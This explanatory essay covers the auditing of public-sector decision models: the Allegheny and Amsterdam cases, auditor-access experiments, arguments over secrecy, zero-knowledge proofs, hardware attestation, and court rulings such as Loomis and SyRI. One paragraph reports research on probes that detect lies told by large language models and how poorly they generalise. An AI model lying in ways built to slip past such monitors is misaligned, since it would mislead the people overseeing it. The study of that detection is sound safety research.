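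The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection in overall accuracy. If that refers to the share of investigations that found a violation, 1,000 investigations would find about 315 violations instead of 210. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance chart for the journalists, called its performance "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the model finds 50% more violations, but on that reading about 685 of the 1,000 people would still be investigated without a violation being found.

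### The Allegheny child-welfare tool

When someone reports possible child neglect in Allegheny County, a call screener uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide whether the county should investigate. Two US non-profits, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, obtained access to much of the inside of the tool. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* lists what they received: the weights of several versions, records very similar to the second version's training data, with about 800 variables, and three months of data from real use in 2021. They had no training data or data from use for the first version or for the third, which was in use when they published. They therefore had translucent access to the tool as a whole and close to full access to the second version.

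Their most useful finding concerns how the county uses the model's scores. The model gives each child a score from 1 to 20, and each score covers 5% of the children in the developers' test data. Screeners see only the highest score in the household, or a label based on it. If any child scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default.

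By design, 15% of the children in the test data score 18 or more. If three siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one is 18 or more would be 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. Siblings share much of their family history, so the real figure is probably lower, but larger families are still more likely to have a child who reaches the threshold.

When each child was scored separately, Black and non-Black families received most scores at similar rates. Under the household rule, the tool labeled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households "high risk". Household size doesn't explain the gap, because Black households also scored higher than non-Black households of the same size. The developers had mostly reported the tool's performance for individual children, so their figures didn't describe the tool that screeners used.

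The training data also let the researchers rebuild the model without certain inputs to measure their effect. The developers had judged the model by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen child whom the county later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child whom it didn't. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. The original model's AUROC was 0.739, and it fell to 0.737 when the researchers left out all data on juvenile probation.

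In 27% of reports about Black households, someone in the household had a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% for other households. The model also used inputs that never expire, such as whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail. Removing all of these "ever in" inputs again left the AUROC at 0.737.

The researchers argue convincingly that keeping such inputs is a policy choice, since accuracy hardly depends on them. But removing them would do little to reduce the tool's racial disparity. In reports involving five or more people, the tool recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Without the "ever in" inputs, the gap fell from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6.

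The researchers also compared real people whose inputs were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had a record of using the county's behavioural health services. Those with the record scored up to 3 points higher, which could trigger an investigation by default for a child who would otherwise score 15. The researchers could have calculated the effect from the weights alone, but the matched records showed that it had affected actual families.

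The ACLU warns that the tool may influence which children the county removes, and so help create the outcomes used to judge it. This matters less for the data the researchers analysed, which cover reports made between 2010 and 2014, because screeners only began using the tool in August 2016, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Any model trained on later cases would be more exposed to the problem. The researchers twice asked the county to comment on their findings, but it didn't respond.

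### Access before full deployment in Amsterdam

Amsterdam gave journalists access to Smart Check, a model meant to flag welfare applications that deserved investigation, while the city was still developing it. When Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in early 2023, the city complied immediately. It couldn't legally share applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned confusion matrices. These covered eight ways of grouping applicants, three sets of data, and the model before and after the city tried to remove its bias.

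The matrices for the original model show how much depends on the choice of measure:

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of the four measures, and on Dutch applicants by the second. The figures also imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones in the data were labelled as worth investigating. The city admitted that these labels involved subjective judgement, so some of that difference may come from the caseworkers.

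Amsterdam chose to equalise the last measure, which it called the false positive share. An auditor can calculate it with only the size of each group and ground truth for the people the model flags, a practical advantage the city didn't emphasise. In the benefits example, it is 7% for group A and 13% for group B.

The city first tried the model on past applications, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be flagged wrongly. The developers then reweighted the training records. Among applications worth investigating, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and they did the opposite among the rest. The gap almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

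From June to August 2023, the city used the new model on all incoming applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, but they were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. Amsterdam shelved the model that November.

Some of the reversal may be due to chance. For example, if the pilot had included 600 women and 600 men and wrongly flagged 20% of the women and 16.4% of the men, the difference would not be statistically significant. Either way, nothing in the code or the list of inputs had pointed to the reversal. The city found the problem by trying the model on new applicants and checking the results. Early access let the journalists follow each step, but the city stopped the model because of the pilot's results.

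The journalists also had to trust Amsterdam, because the city could have returned false figures. They saw no sign that it had, and the results largely matched internal reports. But the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier analysis. It failed to recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the corrected model differed from the published ones by more than rounding error.

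### Trading access against queries and computing power

These cases don't show how much each kind of access contributed, because the auditors had different materials and asked different questions. Goyal and colleagues tested this directly by jointly varying how much of a model the auditor can see, how many queries they can send, and how much computing power they have.

The researchers represented the auditor by a small neural network, called a probe, and used the probe's size as the measure of the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's yes-or-no answers. The next level provided the raw score, and further levels provided the model's hidden layers, which hold the intermediate results of its calculation, starting with the layer closest to the output. The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of resources and tested it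 on models that weren't used in its training.

More queries reduced the typical error in estimating the gap in positive predictions between two groups by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access to the inside of the model by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, and seeing how the model produced those answers doesn't help much if there are too few of them.

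Detecting altered answers gave the opposite result. The simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. To make the swap hard to notice, the researchers chose a similar input with the opposite prediction and about the same confidence. They measured detection by AUROC, here the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen altered answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unaltered one.

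When the auditor saw only yes-or-no answers, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the computing power available. On average, seeing the raw score raised it by 0.08, and seeing the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first hidden layer, closest to the input, added 0.05. The resulting average of about 0.69 is better than chance but far too low to justify accusing anyone over a single answer. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little difference.

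The result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers swapped in the most similar input with the opposite prediction, without matching its confidence, they could detect the swaps almost perfectly from the raw score alone, because the swapped inputs lay close to the model's dividing line. Cheating undetected therefore takes more skill when an office releases scores than when it releases only flags.

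Goyal and colleagues also tested whether probes could detect lies from four large language models, and found that the hidden layer closest to the output gave nearly all the benefit of access to the inside of the model. The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, with an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had.

The results for fairness and altered answers come from small classifiers with five inputs, trained on artificial data. The researchers could also train their probes on about a thousand models for which they already knew the right answer, a collection that someone auditing one benefits model doesn't have. The simulated developer passed on the genuine hidden layers for the swapped input, but a real developer might invent those too. Rotterdam's decision trees have no hidden layers, so auditors couldn't use this form of inside access there.

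The experiment also left out training data, documentation and the model's weights. The most distinctive findings in Rotterdam and Allegheny came from these materials, so the small benefit of access in the fairness test shouldn't count as an argument for withholding them.

### What remains hidden with full access

A complete copy of a model doesn't show what officials do with it. The ACLU cites research by Cheng and colleagues showing that screeners' decisions in Allegheny County reduced the racial disparity by 11% compared with following the tool completely. An audit of the recommendations alone would therefore overstate the disparity in investigations. Screeners had to work out for themselves when to distrust the score. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a study in which screeners had received very little information about the tool and made a game of guessing how it worked.

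The scores officials see may also differ from the ones the model should produce. A glitch in the first version of the Allegheny tool made it show some miscalculated scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined how screeners responded. An auditor running a correct copy of the model on correct data would have obtained the right scores and had no reason to suspect that screeners were seeing wrong ones.

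Comparing decisions before and after a tool's introduction can show its effect without access to the model, if there is also a comparison group. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) used reports that the county must investigate by law as a comparison group. The tool couldn't affect the decision to investigate those reports, so changes in them helped to show what would have happened without it.

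A copy also goes out of date. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and the journalists had only the version used in 2020 and 2021. About 70% of its inputs were the same as in the 2017–18 version, but its scores may have differed considerably. Allegheny County repeatedly changed its rules for acting on scores while using the second version of its tool, so the same score could lead to different treatment in different months.

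Feathers points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that six years passed between the launch of Rotterdam's model and the publication of a full account of how it worked. By then the city had stopped using the model, and it declined to give the journalists details of the replacement it was developing.

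## The reasons given for refusing access, and technical ways to meet them

Public bodies that refuse outsiders access to a model usually cite trade secrets, the risk that people will game the model, the privacy of the people in the data, or security. Any of these can be a good reason, but secrecy also benefits a body whose model has faults, so outsiders can't simply take its word.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) describes this using a term from economics for a situation in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose work is hard to check. Here the public is the principal and the benefits office is the agent. If the office publishes its error rates, it bears most of the harm, such as lawsuits and bad press, while claimants and taxpayers get most of the benefit. The office will therefore tend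 to exaggerate the risks of disclosure, even if nobody there means to deceive.

Cofone and Strandburg would require every organisation to start by publishing how its decisions are distributed across groups and the model's error rate for each group. An organisation with strong disparities would then have to justify them or disclose more. Cofone and Strandburg treat an inability to produce error rates as a failing in itself, which seems harsh on an office that has investigated only the people it flagged.

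Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* gives the example of nH Predict, a model that the US health insurer UnitedHealth used to estimate how long elderly patients would need nursing or rehabilitation. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed against the resulting refusals of coverage won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. The company could have published both figures without revealing any code. The success rate of appeals isn't the model's error rate, because patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. But so few patients appealed that auditors have good reason to check a random sample of the other refusals.

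### Trade secrets

A company may spend years developing software that a competitor with the code could copy in weeks. If public bodies published everything they bought, good suppliers might stay away, and the public would end up with worse models.

The strength of this argument depends on who paid for the work. If the office's own staff built the model, the public has already paid and there is no market share to protect. If a vendor built it to order, the contract price should cover the development. Cofone and Strandburg therefore think the argument is strong only for products that a vendor sells to many customers, such as the record-matching software behind Samagra Vedika. A vendor hoping to resell a made-to-order design would presumably charge more if the contract required publication, but the office could then decide whether publication was worth the higher price.

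Competitors can normally take a rival's product apart or invent the same thing independently, which limits how long a trade secret lasts. Neither is easy with a fraud model, because outsiders can't examine it and only the office has the data. The vendor may therefore be protected by secrecy for much longer than it needs to recover its investment.

The trade secrecy argument also applies to only some of the information an auditor wants. A competitor could copy a model's code or parameters, but it couldn't reproduce the model from a false positive rate. It might cite a high rate to win the next contract, which the office should welcome.

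*Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (Veale, 2017) reports interviews with 27 people who worked on public-sector models in five OECD countries. They did not raise trade secrets as a problem. Many of the public bodies had built their systems themselves or had paid consultants and kept the rights. The British and Dutch prison systems published the weights of their models for predicting reoffending. Veale did not aim for a representative sample, though, and people who agree to an interview may be more open than most. In Telangana, the vendor's claimed rights were enough to block Amnesty International's request.

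### Gaming the model

The head of analytics at one tax agency told Veale that the agency would say which sectors and sizes of business it modelled, but worried that publishing the weights would make the model less useful. This is the most plausible version of the gaming argument, because someone who knows exactly what triggers a flag can avoid being flagged and carry on cheating.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that a disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold. The model must rely on imperfect signs of what it is meant to detect, the disclosure must concern something people can change, the change must be worthwhile for them, and it must improve their result without making them more deserving of it. Most inputs to a benefits model would fail at least one condition.

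| Input | Could a fraudster change it to avoid a flag? |
|---|---|
| Age | No |
| Recent house move | Only by staying put or by hiding the move |
| Declared income | Yes, but a false declaration is what the office is looking for |
| How often the claimant logs in | Yes, at almost no cost |

Only the last input clearly meets all four. It is also a poor reason to suspect anyone, and the French family allowance fund has already dropped this kind of data from its model.

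Accurate models are usually hard to game, because whatever makes them accurate is hard to fake. Cofone and Strandburg give an exception. Police who know where a gang meets can identify its members reliably, but only until the gang finds out and moves. Secrecy makes sense in this case because the gang can change its meeting place whenever it likes.

They also argue that gaming hardly matters for a very inaccurate model, since many of the people who change their behaviour will be escaping a wrong decision. The benefits model flags 260 people, of whom 200 are honest. If all 260 learned how to avoid a flag, the office would spare 200 honest people and miss 60 more frauds. But fraudsters have more reason to study the formula. If all 60 of them avoided the flag and only a tenth of the honest people did, the office would still miss 60 more frauds but spare only 20 honest people. The argument therefore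 depends on who responds to the disclosure, which nobody seems to have measured.

Most of the fears Veale heard were hypothetical, not based on what had happened to a deployed model. Some concerned the agencies' own staff. One tax agency withheld individual risk profiles from its inspectors in case they investigated according to their own idea of how the model worked. It also worried that inspectors might let a fraud grow before acting on it. Such behaviour would also distort the next model, because inspectors' findings become its training data. Keeping the model from the public does not prevent this, and an external auditor might notice it.

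An office can also discourage gaming by investigating some claimants at random, so that nobody can be sure of avoiding investigation. The same checks would supply the missing ground truth. An office that has never measured how many frauds its model misses cannot show that publication would increase the number.

### Security and privacy

The security argument is a version of the gaming argument in which the opponents are better organised. A police contractor told Veale about fears that criminal gangs would send nine people through an application process to find a loophole for a tenth. A gang that does this learns from the decisions, so withholding documents won't stop it. But publishing the formula would let the gang find the loophole without the nine test applications, which is a fair reason to keep some weights and thresholds from the general public.

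The risk of gaming is a weaker reason for withholding totals. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions withheld which groups its model selected more often because it thought the details would help fraudsters. In theory, a fraud ring could submit claims only in the names of people from the least-flagged group. In the benefits example, a ring would gain nothing by doing this, because the model catches 60% of frauds in both groups even though it flags fewer people in group A. Publishing recall (the share of frauds caught) by group would be more useful to a ring if recall differed between groups. Cofone and Strandburg's view that error rates raise no legitimate concern about gaming is therefore slightly too strong, though such cases must be rare.

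The privacy argument is the strongest of the four where it applies. Benefit records can cover people's health, debts and relationships. Claimants had to provide this information, and every extra copy raises the risk of loss or theft. Rotterdam accidentally released thousands of records while trying to protect them.

But this argument concerns records, so it gives no reason to withhold the list of inputs, the threshold or the design documents. The office can also add noise to totals for small groups. Whether the argument justifies withholding the parameters is less clear. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) cites research showing that outsiders can sometimes extract training data from a deployed model. A formula with 30 coefficients fitted to thousands of people can store little about any one of them, but a large, flexible model can store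 much more.

### What a confidential auditor reveals

All four arguments are mainly about what the wrong people would do with the information. An office can give sensitive material to an auditor who signs a non-disclosure agreement. If the auditor keeps to the agreement, competitors and claimants learn only what is in the published report. A court can restrict the material to the lawyers and experts in a case. Cofone and Strandburg also mention "walled gardens", which limit who gets access and which tests they may run.

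The report can still reveal details useful to fraudsters. A false positive rate of 13.7% wouldn't help them, but the finding that house moves account for nine-tenths of a gap reveals that the model uses house moves and how important they are. The auditor could give that detail only to a regulator, but then claimants who have just moved wouldn't know what to challenge.

Confidentiality also means that the public has to trust the auditor. Cofone and Strandburg accept that this creates a second principal-agent problem, and advise paying attention to who funds the auditor. The terms of the agreement matter just as much, because the public may learn nothing from the audit if the office can veto publication, as Amnesty International feared a vendor might.

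### Secure data rooms and remote analysis

In a secure data room, the records stay on a computer that the office or a trusted third party controls. The auditor works on that computer, in person or over a remote connection, and can't copy anything out. Staff check each table of results before releasing it. In remote analysis, the auditor writes the code, perhaps testing it on artificial records, and staff run it and return the results, so the auditor never sees the real records. Amsterdam did something similar when it ran the journalists' tests and sent back confusion matrices.

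Either arrangement gives the auditor much more than totals chosen by the office. An auditor who finds a 6-point gap, for example, can then check whether it disappears among people who have moved recently.

The checks on results are necessary. Suppose an auditor asks how many of 1,000 claimants the model flagged, then asks the same about 999 of them. The difference reveals whether the model flagged the person left out. But strict checks can hide the groups most in need of an audit. If staff withhold every count below 10, the results will omit a group of 50 people of whom the model flagged eight (16%).

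Access to a data room doesn't prove that the records in it are complete or that the model in it is the deployed one. With remote analysis, the auditor also has to trust staff to run the code unchanged. The auditor can take some simple precautions, such as comparing the number of records with published caseload figures and looking up a few claimants who have agreed to share their real decisions. An independent host would stop the office from seeing the auditor's questions in advance.

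*Privacy-Preserving Verification of ML Preprocessing via Model Behavior Indicators* (Li, Halimi and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for auditors who can query a model but can't see its training data. The method tests whether the developers prepared the data as they said, for example by removing duplicate records. The developers release a sample with random noise added to every record. The auditor trains some reference models on data prepared with every step and others on data with one step left out, then checks which the real model resembles in accuracy, outputs and the inputs that influence it.

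With strong noise (ε = 0.1), the method kept an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 75%. If half the test cases were positive, a detector that called every case positive would score 67%, so this performance is enough to justify further questions but not an accusation. The developers also supply the sample and could alter it if they were dishonest.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

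A zero-knowledge proof lets the office convince an auditor that a claim about its model is true without disclosing the model or the data. The office first publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, which is a short code that fixes the parameters without revealing them, like the digest in an oblivious audit. The office commits to a set of records in the same way.

The office then runs the model on the records and counts the people in each group (N) and the flags (c). It produces a proof that every flag follows from the committed parameters and records, that the counts are right, and that

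$$\left|\frac{c_A}{N_A} - \frac{c_B}{N_B}\right| \le \theta$$

where θ is the largest gap the rule allows. To do this, software breaks the whole calculation into simple arithmetic steps and proves that the hidden numbers satisfy every step. The auditor checks the proof against the commitments. The chance that a false claim passes is negligible, and the auditor learns nothing else about the model or the records. With flag rates of 10% and 16%, the office could prove that the gap is at most 7 points, but it couldn't prove that the gap is at most 2.

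This addresses the objections about trade secrets, gaming and privacy, because the auditor never receives anything sensitive. But the auditor gets answers only to questions agreed in advance. Journalists found the problem with the number of people under 27 in Rotterdam's training data by examining the data, and nobody would have thought to ask the city for a proof about that number beforehand.

In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) tried the method on real US mortgage applications from 2022. Their model was a formula with four inputs, such as income and loan amount, and they measured the gap between white and nonwhite applicants. A single proof could not add up more than a few thousand records, so they split 32,768 applications into 32 batches and combined the results. The proved gap was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap for the full set of test records.

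Uddin and colleagues also found a fault in the data. The software had treated a placeholder code as a real value, which distorted the fairness figure and caused a proof to fail. A less extreme error might have gone unnoticed, because a proof shows only that the office did the calculation correctly, not that its inputs were right. They responded by publishing fixed rules for cleaning the data and committing to them.

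*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids running the model on individual records, which makes proofs for large models much faster. It calculates an upper limit on the gap between the groups from the model's parameters, the average of each input in each group, and the furthest that anyone's value lies from that average. It then proves that the calculation is correct. The limit holds for any population that fits these averages and distances.

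However, it applies to the gap in average scores, which can be much smaller than the gap in flags. If everyone in group A scored 0.14 and everyone in group B scored 0.16, the averages would differ by only 0.02, but an office with a threshold of 0.15 would flag all of group B and nobody in group A.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) starts with a proof like the one for the benefits office and then checks real decisions against the committed model. The table gives measured times for all three systems. The researchers used different computers, so the times are only a rough guide.

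| System | What the proof covers | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin and colleagues | Gap in positive predictions, 32,768 applications | Four-input formula | Under 4 seconds for each of 32 batches |
| Uddin and colleagues | Calibration error, same applications | Four-input formula | About 15 seconds for each of 32 batches |
| Zhang and colleagues | Upper limit on the gap in average scores | Neural network, 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
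| Franzese and colleagues | Gap in positive predictions, 45,222 income records | Simple formula | 157 seconds |
| Franzese and colleagues | Real decisions, 7,600 of them checked in detail | Simple formula | About 83 minutes |

These computing requirements are low enough for a yearly audit of the simple formulas that many public bodies use. Earlier systems could be far slower. Franzese and colleagues report that one needed about four minutes to prove a single decision by a network with only 130 parameters.

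Researchers have extended the method to training. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes a way to prove that a committed model was produced by running XGBoost, a common program for training tree-based models, on a committed dataset. The proof would expose anyone who edited the model after training. It wouldn't show that the dataset represented the public or that its labels were right, and developers could still train many models and commit only to the one they liked.

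### Remote attestation

Remote attestation uses hardware to show which program a computer ran. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. As Bicakci explains, when the processor loads the program and its settings, it calculates a short code from them, called a measurement. The auditor sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs the number and the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

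The auditor then checks that the signature is genuine, that the random number is the one just sent, and that the measurement matches the approved program. Unless somebody trustworthy has examined that program, a matching measurement shows only that the office ran the same unknown program again.

Bicakci proposes attestation for public agencies that use language models to help score grant applications. Each application would get a signed, timestamped record linking the file as submitted, the cleaned-up version, the model and scoring rules, and the result. An applicant who appealed could have an auditor confirm that the agency had used the declared model on the right file and hadn't changed the score afterwards. Bicakci notes that this doesn't make the score fair or correct. The same kind of record would work for a model that scores benefit claims.

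Attestation is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the program runs at almost its normal speed, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Uddin and colleagues note that researchers have broken the protection on some Intel processors with the Foreshadow and Plundervolt attacks. They consider the choice between the two methods a matter of policy. When a benefits office is being audited, trusting a chip maker with no interest in the result seems a smaller risk than trusting the office.

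### Connecting a proof to real decisions

Both methods can produce a valid certificate for an unfair system. The benefits office could choose records in which equal shares of both groups had moved house, then prove that its real model shows no gap on those records. It could also commit to a fair model, prove that this model is fair, and use a different one on claimants.

To stop the office from choosing convenient records, someone else has to select them at random. Uddin and colleagues propose that the auditor issue a random number that determines which records go into the proof. They note that a bank could still cheat by first removing unfavorable records from the pool, so it must commit to the whole pool before anyone knows the number, ideally when it files the same records with its regulator. The number should come from a public source that neither side controls, on a date fixed in advance,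 so that a friendly regulator can't wait for a number that favors the bank. They have designed this procedure but not yet built it.

Zhang and colleagues' method needs no sample, because the averages can come from a census. But benefit claimants differ from the general population, so an auditor would need reliable averages for the caseload.

Franzese and colleagues deal with both kinds of cheating by auditing the decisions themselves. Whenever a customer gets a decision, the customer sends the auditor a commitment to the inputs and the result. This takes about a quarter of a second and reveals nothing. Later, the company proves that the gap across all its recorded decisions is within the limit. The auditor then picks ν decisions at random from each group, and the company must prove that each one came from the committed model and matches what the customer sent. If the company has altered the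 measured gap by ε, the auditor catches it with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}$$

If the benefits office tried to hide 4 of its 6 points, this check would need about 150 decisions from each group to give the auditor a 95% chance of catching it. The guarantee is cautious, since about 75 from each group would be enough if the office had altered only group B's decisions. Detecting small changes takes far more decisions. With 1,000 from each group, a 1-point change has at most a 0.7% chance of going undetected. Franzese and colleagues give about 5 in a billion for this case, but that figure is for the 3,800 decisions per group in their experiments.

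The design assumes that customers send in their own details and get an answer. A benefits office scores claimants who haven't asked to be scored, uses records they may never have seen, and doesn't tell them the result, so they can't commit to information they don't know.

The office would therefore have to issue receipts. Each time it scored someone, it could send that person a commitment to the inputs, score and flag, and lodge a copy with an independent body. The commitment reveals none of these, so it wouldn't warn a suspect. After any investigation, the office would send the readable version, and the claimant could check the inputs and compare the commitment with the earlier one. An auditor would calculate the flag rates from all the lodged decisions and demand proofs for a random sample. With attestation, the signed record could serve as the receipt, and the office wouldn't need a separate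 proof for each sampled decision.

Some claimants would have to check their receipts, because otherwise an office could lodge decisions it never acted on. Even then, an official might open a file on someone the model hadn't flagged, or ignore a flag. The auditor would have to compare the receipts with the investigation files to find out how often that happens.

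## Public accountability when a government model cannot be tested

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

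If the benefits office stops a claimant's payments after the model flags her, she can correct a wrong address on her form, but she can't show that the model treated a correct address unreasonably. If the office bought the model, its staff may know only what they read in the vendor's brochure. The vendor could explain the model, but it is accountable to the office under a contract and has no obligation to the claimant.

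She can still go to court, where the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. Withholding the evidence helps the office if she must prove that the model is faulty, but weakens its case if the office must prove that the model is sound.

### A secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales, and the judge cited them when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the scores because the developer, Northpointe, kept secret how it weighed the factors.

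In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected Loomis's argument. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that the vote was 7–0 and that the tool's developer had said he didn't design it for sentencing. The court reasoned that Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often police had arrested him. He could correct wrong answers and argue that other facts showed the scores were too high. The judge had the same copy of the assessment as Loomis, so the judge had no secret information about him.

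This reasoning is weak. Checking the answers can reveal a wrong input, but not a mistake in the calculation. A defendant who points to a steady job doesn't know whether it is already factored into the score. And although the judge and the defendant had the same copy, neither could check the score.

Because the method was secret, the court never found out how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it treated being male as a risk factor, which would give a man a higher score than an otherwise identical woman. The state said that COMPAS scored men and women in the same way and then compared each man with other men, which could give him a lower score than the woman. The court held that taking gender into account makes the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't proved that the judge relied on gender in sentencing him.

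The court did set limits. A COMPAS score can't be the deciding factor, and any report containing one must warn the judge of four things:

- The developer has withheld how it weighs the factors.
- Nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have asked whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.

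These warnings give a judge reason to trust the score less but don't indicate how much less or whether the score is likely to be too high or too low.

### Scores that Houston's teachers could not check

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model that estimates how much a teacher improves pupils' test results. The software company SAS ran the model and sent the district the scores. A teacher was placed in the lowest of five categories if their score divided by its standard error was below −2. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

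A tiny error could therefore change a teacher's category. For a teacher with a standard error of 2, a score of −3.98 gives an index of −1.99, and a score of −4.02 gives −2.01. Only the second score puts the teacher in the lowest category.

SAS withheld its code from both the school district and the teachers. The United States District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) that the school district never checked the scores or paid anyone else to check them. The school district also conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert witness could not reproduce the scores either, despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher could.

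The district also would not promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong. The model compares teachers with one another, so correcting one score meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change other teachers' scores. The court concluded that a teacher could verify her own score only with the data used to calculate all the others.

The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory's samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. A general description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for the samples, and the same reasoning applied to a general description of EVAAS offered without a chance to test the scores.

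The district objected that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but held that the secrets didn't entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. If a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". This seems the right way to handle a vendor's secrets, because it separates the company's right to keep its code private from the government's right to dismiss people based on that code.

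The ruling was narrow. It let the teachers' due process claim go to trial but didn't decide it. The judge dismissed their claim that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational measure of teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and so didn't decide how well the scores measured teaching.

The district said it had ended its contract with SAS in 2016. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported the settlement that followed in October 2017. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores, set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals and pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

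### A model withheld from the judges

The Dutch state went further than Northpointe or SAS by withholding its model from the court that had to rule on it. SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, linked government records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, and the state had applied it only in areas the state called "problem districts". The human rights organisation NJCM and others sued, arguing that SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

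NJCM described SyRI as a dragnet that used data mining and deep learning, while the state described it as a simple decision tree that looked for discrepancies between files. The state refused to disclose the risk indicators or the model, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour. The Hague District Court (2020) found that it therefore couldn't check the state's description. It accepted for the sake of argument that SyRI wasn't using deep learning at the time, but noted that the law allowed its use.

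During the case, the state explained that each indicator carried points and that a total above a cut-off produced a potential hit. The points depended partly on rarity, with rarer indicators scoring higher, but a rare circumstance isn't necessarily suspicious. If an unusual but lawful living arrangement were more common among migrants, they could collect points for it. An auditor would need the indicators and the results to check whether this happened. The state said that inspectors had validated the indicators, but gave the court no way to verify this.

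The people affected knew even less, because the law didn't require the state to tell them that they were the subject of a risk report. Many would therefore have had no reason to complain. A report could stay on file for two years.

Under Article 8, a state has to justify interfering with private life, so the missing evidence counted against the government. The court held that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and therefore unlawful. It found that nobody could tell whether the safeguards against discrimination worked, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It also accepted that fighting fraud was important enough to justify some intrusion.

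The judges considered whether independent oversight could make up for the secrecy, but found very little such oversight. The data protection authority monitored the system only in general terms and after the fact. An advisory group looked at proposed projects, but its advice wasn't binding, and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The judges left open the possibility that stronger safeguards could have saved the system even if the model wasn't published.

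### The source code of a Spanish benefit program

In Spain, a program called BOSCO decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and the program returns a green or red flag that the company must follow. No official reviews the result, and refused applicants don't normally get a reason. BOSCO applies legal rules on matters such as income and doesn't predict anything.

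Civio, a non-profit that monitors public institutions, asked for BOSCO's source code, specifications and test results in September 2018. After a ruling by Spain's transparency council, the ministry withheld the code but released a description of how the program worked and a set of test cases, both listed in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. Civio said it had found that BOSCO wrongly refused some widows and asked large families for a form of consent that the law didn't require. Two lower courts nevertheless upheld the refusal to release the code.

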